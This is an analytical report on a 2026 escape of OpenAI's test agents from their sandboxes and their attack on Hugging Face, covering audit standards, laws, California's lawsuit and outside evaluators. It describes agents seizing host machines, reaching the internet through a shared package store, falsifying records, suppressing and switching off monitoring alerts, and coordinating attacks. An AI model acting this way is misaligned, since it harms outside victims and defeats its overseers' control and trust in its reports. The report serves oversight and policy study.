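| Many workloads used the same credential | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on access; Cloud Security Alliance on credentials | Yes, though the auditor might have accepted it as a design choice |
| Sandboxes shared one package store | NIST on registries; Cloud Security Alliance on software components | The auditor would have seen the store and probably approved of it |
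| Agents could take control of the machine under their sandbox | NIST on shared kernels and host flaws | The auditor would have seen the design but had little basis for calling it a fault |
| A host ran a kernel with a publicly known flaw | SOC 2, ISO 27001, NIST and Cloud Security Alliance on patching | Only if OpenAI had missed its own deadline |
| Sandboxes could reach the internet through the store | NIST on network access; SOC 2 on network diagrams | Probably not, unless someone tested the route |
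| Staff did not stop a run after an alert | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on responding to incidents | Probably not |

The shared credential is the easiest for an auditor to find, because it was a lasting feature of the system and would have been visible on any day. However, OpenAI had introduced it deliberately so that agents could install software, and an auditor who saw the sandboxes as parts of one company's system might not have objected. The problem is obvious only if the auditor treats each sandbox as a separate and possibly hostile user.

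An auditor might have counted the package store as a strength, since OpenAI used it to keep sandboxes from contacting public software sites directly. But a careful reader of the standards could have asked how the store's contents were checked. On 9 July, an agent got the store to keep one of the agent's own files under a trusted file's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the file. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditors look for digital signatures on containers, and a receiving system that checks those signatures could reject a substitute like this.

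OpenAI says that the flaw in the Linux kernel was recent and public, but not how long a fix had been available, so it is unclear whether the patching was late. The AICPA's revised guidance emphasises prompt patching, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. An auditor would normally compare repair dates with the company's own deadlines. Modal, for instance, allows itself 24 hours for a critical flaw, a week for a serious one and a month for a medium one, counted from the release of a fix. These are respectable deadlines for a cloud company, but a host could have met them and still been vulnerable to OpenAI's agents, which needed less than a day.

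Indirect egress is the most important of the six weaknesses and one of the hardest for a routine audit to find. An auditor checking a sandbox's rules would have correctly confirmed that it had no direct connection to the internet. Wolf & Company notes that the revised SOC 2 guidance asks for accurate network and data-flow diagrams. A good diagram would have shown that the package store had an outside connection, and a suspicious auditor might have asked what stopped a sandbox from using it. But OpenAI could have answered that the store accepted only proper requests for packages, and nobody would have known otherwise until someone attacked the store.

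The unheeded alert arrived on a single day, 27 June. An auditor who examined 25 randomly chosen days from a year would have about a 7% chance (25/365) of including that day. Even then, the auditor would have found that staff had received the alert, investigated it, identified the cause and recorded a decision, as a response process should require. The decision was wrong, but auditors who test the process rarely have the knowledge to overrule the people who run it, and doing so is rarely their job.

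The standards therefore mention all six weaknesses in some form, and a routine audit would probably have flagged one or two. Changing the assumptions behind the audit would help more than writing a new standard. An auditor who treated the agent as an attacker would judge the shared credential differently, ask for a penetration test of the package store, and ask why responders let the run continue after the agent had begun using the store to get into the network.

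### What "reasonable" can mean for a sandbox attacked from inside

Cloud companies rent machines to strangers, so they have long had to assume that some customers are hostile. Their security practices offer a starting point for judging a research sandbox, though they weren't designed for AI evaluations. A provider wouldn't give all its customers the same password or let them leave files for one another in a shared store. It seems reasonable to expect a developer running thousands of capable agents on one cluster to separate them at least as well as a cloud provider separates its customers.

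OpenAI argues in its defence that it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. This is persuasive for the undiscovered flaws in the package store, since a standard that required perfect software would be useless. It is less persuasive for the shared credential and the areas that agents could read without logging in, because engineers who keep ordinary cloud customers separated from each other would have recognised both as mistakes. The argument is also weaker after the warning of 27 June.

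Treating agents as ordinary hostile customers isn't enough for the strongest models. OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws within a few weeks, which such customers rarely do. OpenAI sensibly concludes in its technical report that an operator should assume its models can find new flaws and should never rely on a single control. Isolation can then count as reasonable if one unknown flaw doesn't let an agent reach outsiders and the operator notices the first failure in time to stop the run. An operator can meet this test without knowing in advance which flaw the agent will find.

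The same reasoning changes what counts as timely patching. When a serious flaw in the sandbox's own software becomes public, an operator could stop the agents that might be able to exploit it and restart them after the update, instead of relying on a patching deadline set in days. This delays research, but much less than rebuilding a cluster would, and an auditor could easily check it by comparing patch dates with run dates.

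A technical standard would also need regular revision, because an isolation layer that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would face the same difficulty, and would have to assess a particular day in the past using only the evidence the developer had kept.

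## What does the law require, and could a court call weak isolation unreasonable?

The main laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the EU mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk, protect model weights and report serious incidents. None of them sets a minimum level of isolation for a research environment. A court could still find weak isolation unlawful under much older rules about nuisance, deception or negligence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, relies on nuisance and deception.

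### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. It must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This is the closest SB 53 comes to containment. Developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of these internal risks, by default every three months.

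Under SB 53, a single incident is "catastrophic" only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A developer could probably comply with a framework that hardly mentions package stores or network routes. But if the developer promises a certain kind of sandbox in its framework, breaking that promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a model release, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

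Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack might qualify on this ground, because OpenAI's agents falsified some records and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that a few false records don't show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

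New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with the same focus on published frameworks and the same revenue threshold. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The EU's duties

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's explanatory text lists leaks, theft and unauthorised access as examples of what this security should prevent, so the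 emphasis is again on protecting the model.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. The chapter treats a model that copies itself out or sabotages systems as a kind of insider threat, and its measures against insiders include sandboxes such as virtual machines. But the chapter doesn't specify how strong a sandbox should be or which services it may reach.

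The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion is in tension with the duty to manage risks from development. The European Commission's guidelines reduce that tension by starting a model's lifecycle at its main training run. It is less clear which rules apply to a research model that the developer never intends to sell, such as the one that many of OpenAI's agents ran on in July.

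Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and that month it issued binding requests for information on security practices. A company that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine. The Commission uses these requests to gather evidence, and receiving one doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. The Commission can also use them to ask about sandboxes and network routes that no published framework describes.

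| Law | Protection of model weights | Containment of agents | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework must cover it | No set level, though the framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
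| EU AI Act and code | The Act requires adequate cybersecurity | The code lists sandboxes but sets no level | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic took about eight months to discover and disclose its January incident, and most of that time would not have counted toward a deadline. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident long after it happened.

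### What California alleges against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he claimed that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. SB 53 contains no such general duty, so the state has to rely on other law to establish one.

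Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, no state had previously sued over these cyberattacks. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows others to be added.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them, with too little oversight, in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

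According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, one of its security tools had raised an alert the day before Hugging Face confirmed the link. The discrepancy makes little difference to the state's argument, because in both accounts the agents had been reaching the internet for more than a week.

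California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Without a definition of "lost control", we can't tell from the figure how often outsiders were harmed. Many of the 80 may also have fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold, which would help explain why the public had not heard of them.

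The state brings two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This is an unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

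California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

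OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said the company's response since July had included detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Boone also reports that Bonta's complaint uses one of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In early October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

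### What the court could order

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), this would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

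The penalties could be small. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, two defendants would together owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. The total would be much larger if the court counted every person who saw a misleading statement. Even then, the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably have the greatest practical effect. The judge would also have to define a "secure" environment so that the company could tell whether it was obeying the order.

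The case is at an early stage, and no court had ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", but it mentions no further step in court.

### How courts judge reasonable care

People who call a developer careless usually mean, in legal terms, that it was negligent. A person or company is negligent if it owes someone reasonable care, fails to take that care, and harms them as a result. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable from the circumstances at the time, and they can do so even if no statute lists the required precautions.

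Courts first consider whether the harm was foreseeable. It is usually enough that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if not the exact sequence of events. A developer may have had no way to know about a particular flaw in its package store, but it could still have expected a model skilled at finding flaws to find one somewhere.

Industry custom also counts as evidence. If every competent developer used microVMs, one that used ordinary containers would need to explain why. But following custom isn't a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeal decided in 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Few tug owners supplied radios, and no law required them. The court still held the tugs' owner responsible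 because radios were cheap and would have prevented the loss.

Courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the *T.J. Hooper* opinion, later expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, B should be compared with the *reduction* in expected loss. Juries rarely calculate this, but the formula makes the reasoning easier to see.

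Suppose a developer is about to run a month of hacking tests (all numbers here are invented). Giving each sandbox its own read-only package store would cost $2 million, mostly through delay, and would cut the risk that an agent gets out and harms someone by 80%. The average loss from an escape is $100 million.

| Invented situation | Chance of a harmful escape | Expected loss avoided | Is skipping the $2 million precaution negligent by the formula? |
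|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 1% | 0.8 × 1% × $100 million = $0.8 million | No |
| After staff find agents using the store to get into the network | 10% | 0.8 × 10% × $100 million = $8 million | Yes |
| No warning signs, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster | 1% and 0.01% | $0.8 million + 0.8 × 0.01% × $50 billion = $4.8 million | Yes |

The second row shows why a warning matters so much legally. The precaution and its cost stay the same, but what the developer knows has changed. The third row shows the formula's main weakness. The result depends mostly on a rare disaster whose probability nobody has good data on, so each side could hire an expert to produce the answer it wants. Some precautions avoid this argument because they take almost no time or money, such as checking that a supposedly offline machine really is offline, which takes a few minutes.

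### Why California's claims are different

California did not need to sue for negligence, and its two claims raise somewhat different questions. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT does include two negligence counts, along with counts for product liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

For the deception part of its case, California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. OpenAI could lose on this point even if its isolation was average or good for its industry, if it had promised more than it delivered. Proving that the isolation was terrible would not be enough for California to win if OpenAI had made no misleading statements about it. Other developers might therefore learn from a ruling on deception to be careful about what they say publicly, but get no clear guidance on how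 well to isolate their sandboxes.

The nuisance claim is closer to the question of reasonable care, because the court weighs the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. But the court considers the effect on the public as well as the defendant's precautions, and the state can sue to remove a danger before more people are harmed. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. California similarly stresses what OpenAI knew about its models.

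OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the nuisance claim. The Hugging Face attack directly affected a handful of companies, and an attack on a few private servers looks more like a wrong against their owners than an interference with the public. Reuters reports that the state relies partly on disruption to Californians' use of their property. To show an effect on a considerable number of people, the state will probably need to point to the other incidents and the risk to anyone with an internet-connected computer, and the court may find that argument unconvincing.

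### Would OpenAI's isolation fail the test?

The strongest evidence of foreseeability is what OpenAI's own staff knew. Some saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and others let a run continue after the 27 June alert. Bonta also points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Those general warnings are weaker evidence than the June alert because they don't show that OpenAI expected its own sandbox to fail.

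A court could excuse OpenAI for not fixing flaws nobody had reported. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store and, according to Boone, in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI can argue that it had no reason to expect such an attack if a victim in the same industry had seen nothing like it. Judges and juries are also prone to hindsight bias, and warnings that look obvious in a lawsuit may have been a few messages among thousands.

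The lack of a specific standard for sandboxes also helps OpenAI, but less than it may seem, because courts regularly judge conduct that no specific rule covers, as in the tugboat case. Some of what OpenAI did, such as giving many workloads the same credential, also went against standards that already existed for ordinary cloud systems.

The remark about being singled out could support either side. If other developers isolated their tests no better, that is evidence of an industry custom. But a careful developer should guard against a problem that every major developer has identified. This second argument is weaker because Anthropic and the others found their incidents only after OpenAI's became public. In early July, few people outside these companies could have said what normal practice was.

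A court assessing reasonable care would probably reach different conclusions for different dates. The case against OpenAI is fairly weak for April, when an agent left the first known file in the store. It seems strongest for 27 June and for 7 July, when OpenAI restarted cybersecurity evaluations. By 20 September, OpenAI had publicly called the July attack a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times reports, so it could hardly describe another escape as unforeseeable. But according to the available accounts, that escape did little harm, so a victim would have almost nothing to claim.

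Much depends on what OpenAI's staff knew on those dates, and so far the public has mostly OpenAI's version. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial may prevent that.

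## Who checks these environments today, and what are they allowed to see?

Several groups already check parts of what frontier developers do, including the developers' own security staff and boards, security firms, non-profit evaluators and government institutes. The outsiders mostly examine models, or the software that monitors models, and they see what the developer agrees to show them. A lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to hand over internal records.

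### Checks inside the company

The engineers who run a research environment know it best. At OpenAI, they also organise its red-teaming, which OpenAI describes as continuous. This red-teaming tests isolation more directly than any other check described here, but OpenAI's own employees judge the results.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. These reviews help keep a badly behaved model away from customers, but they do less to keep it inside a sandbox, because the first comes at the end of the research stage, when the riskiest tests may already be over.

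An internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit above these reviews. OpenAI says they "may" review and oversee its decisions, so an outsider can't tell which decisions reach them.

The board committee matters because the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that kept responsibility for safety when the company restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls the July incident the most significant test of that arrangement so far. In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns, but an accident during testing can happen before any decision about release. Directors also rely on staff for information. The leaders who handled OpenAI's response in early July had not heard about the agents' message board, so the directors probably hadn't either.

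Many large companies have an internal audit department that checks whether other departments follow the company's rules. It usually reports to the board instead of the managers whose work it examines. At a frontier developer, internal auditors could compare the list of high-risk workloads with the network rules that applied to each workload on a given day. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, such as a head of internal audit. Internal auditors are still employees, though, and they rarely publish what they find.

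### Firms that a developer hires

After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI says helped validate its main findings. Such firms investigate break-ins by tracing stolen credentials and reconstructing what happened on a server, which is quite different from evaluating a model's behaviour.

The client normally decides what such a firm examines and whether anyone else reads its report. Validating a company's findings is also narrower than looking for things the company missed. A firm could confirm everything in OpenAI's chronology without testing whether the rebuilt environment is secure.

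The auditors behind OpenAI's security certificates are independent accountants and certification bodies, but the company pays them too, and their work covers its products.

### Outsiders who test models

Until recently, outsiders who assessed a frontier developer mostly tested its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence for, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

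METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was of this type. OpenAI let METR use the finished model over an internet connection, along with a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and it received updated written answers to an earlier questionnaire about the company. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The post is dated 26 June, the same day that OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package store, which METR could not have discovered with the access it had.

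Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK's AISI, have voluntary agreements with OpenAI. In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis CAISI found a way past those protections. Its demonstration attack could take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and it worked about half the time.

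This is good evidence that government testers have skills relevant to isolation. It also suggests that they need time and some knowledge of how a system fits together, since CAISI's first impression was too favourable and OpenAI had given it early access. But ChatGPT Agent is a product, and CAISI could examine it because OpenAI wanted the help. A voluntary agreement doesn't let an institute enter a research environment uninvited or order a repair. AISI runs many of its tests on its own machines, where it had its own incident in July.

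### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood Research investigation into the Hugging Face attack went further than these model tests by examining what had happened inside a developer's own environment. It is the best available test of what an outsider can learn under conditions the developer sets.

OpenAI at first offered the three investigators two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments. They returned again on 15 and 16 August, after their second draft had pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

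The return visits improved the findings. Agents' messages often contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators first took for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to the agent that organised much of the work on the message board. A team that had left after two days could easily have underestimated how far a single agent was directing the others.

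Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the models' raw reasoning. To read all the transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to finish about 72 a day, and every one was extremely long. The team therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Many of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. In one case, an analysis agent summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

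The investigators took no fee, in line with METR's policy, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Because the credits gave METR no money, they are a much weaker source of bias than a fee. However, the credits still made the investigation dependent on OpenAI, because most non-profits would struggle to pay for that much analysis. OpenAI also raised its usual limits on how fast the investigators could run its models.

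OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

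Readers can't see what a redaction removed, so the investigators stated on the first page that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because it lets a company keep its secrets while someone who has read the full version tells the public whether the cuts matter. It works only if the evaluators have the right to say so when the cuts do matter.

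The scope was the most serious restriction for anyone interested in isolation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own cluster, how OpenAI investigated the incident, and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

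They could therefore explain in detail how agents persuaded one another to join an attack, but could say nothing about how agents obtained credentials for the cloud control plane. An infrastructure auditor would probably want to examine that part first, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

### Should METR have accepted these terms?

Some critics of the arrangement thought that three people and six days were far too little for an incident of this size. Others objected that the investigators could not experiment on the internal model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Critics also commonly complained that OpenAI could present the result as independent while controlling the scope, the redactions and any future invitation.

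*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, as saying that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the assessment was "not exactly a complete study". The investigators say much the same in their own section on limitations.

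METR's reasons, given in a footnote to the report, are that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that a difficult experience might make developers less willing to invite anyone in again. They acknowledge that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their main claims.

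That unusually candid admission largely concedes the critics' point. An investigator who hopes to be invited back will consider how the host will react to the report, even if every statement in it is true.

The report was still useful. It contradicted OpenAI's view of the agents' goals and described successful falsification of records, which the company probably did not welcome. Without access, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's account. The terms METR accepted therefore look reasonable for a first investigation. They would be a poor permanent arrangement because the developer, unlike an airline after a crash, can withdraw investigators' access after any report it dislikes.

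### A closer look, with less to publish

While this investigation was going on, METR and Redwood were also piloting a different arrangement, embedded evaluation, in which an outside assessor works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher at OpenAI assessing the software that the company uses to monitor its agents.

The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. AI companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals, and these precautions seem a sensible response. They slow the work but don't stop a reviewer from reading the code.

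The evaluators found several weaknesses in the monitoring and related safeguards, but they have not verified OpenAI's patches. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the visit, but the review covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July. The public summary in October therefore described the system as it had been at least three months earlier.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently tell readers about the redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

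| | Incident investigation | Embedded pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July | OpenAI's monitoring system |
| People and time | Three investigators, six days on site | Two researchers, between 21 July and 11 August |
| What they saw | Messages and transcripts | Internal code, documents and some staff |
| What the public got | A long, detailed report | A broad summary |
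| Telling readers about redactions | Allowed | Not allowed without OpenAI's agreement |
| Checking the repairs | Out of scope | Not done |

The pilot gave outsiders a better view of OpenAI's systems but left the public knowing less about the results. A developer that opens its code to outsiders may reasonably want tighter secrecy, because describing a monitor's weakness could help an agent evade the monitor. That justifies withholding details for a while, but it is harder to see why an evaluator shouldn't say that something important is missing, since that reveals nothing an agent or a rival could use.

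### From "employee-like access" to four pilots

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day and spoke of "employee-like access".

Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies such a period, and it protects the public as long as it has an end date.

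A week later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Isolation is a safety control, so an assessor could fairly cite that wording when asking to test it.

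**Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against OpenAI, whether demanding tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

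METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by illegitimate means). It takes no payment. A longer assessment may follow in early 2027.

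**Goodfire**, which works on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), will monitor training runs and help debug them. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for this work, although Goodfire will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but this relationship is not well suited to an auditor.

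### How independent are the November assessors?

The clearest evidence that these pilots fall short of Altman's promise comes from Transluce, one of the groups taking part. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. That restriction is a serious gap for anyone trying to understand what happened in July, when many of the agents ran on an internal research model.

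Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It will publicly report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say whether redactions made a meaningful difference. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, so its members won't have to rely on a summary by OpenAI's management. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee.

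Contact with staff is harder. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to speak to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help assessors find blind spots.

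OpenAI's history supports her. An assessor who could talk freely to staff, or search their messages, might have learned about the agents' message board from the team that saw it in May. If the assessor could interview only people on a list, the list would have had to include someone who knew about it.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer mentions that some sandboxes still have an outside connection, and OpenAI declines to confirm this. Apollo would have to find proof in records it may not have. It could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and an auditor should want better evidence than a casual remark. But it makes Apollo's access to records much more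 important.

Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge, thezvi reports. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation, and OpenAI says it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi argues, employees may now be more reluctant to speak to assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He says nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

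OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, since the assessors will see more than outsiders usually have but much less than an employee does.

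### Does any agreement cover isolation?

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four agreements cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's announcement is about alignment tests. None of the tasks set out for the four groups is to check whether a sandbox can reach the internet, whether one compromised service exposes others, or who can change the network boundary.

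Some of the work comes close to checking the environments themselves. METR may find records of agents trying to leave their sandboxes during the large training run. Apollo may find that training rewarded such attempts, as OpenAI's own review of past training suggested. Such findings would help explain why agents try to leave, but they wouldn't establish whether the sandboxes will hold next time, because a log with no recorded attempts can mean either that no agent tried or that the monitors missed an attempt.

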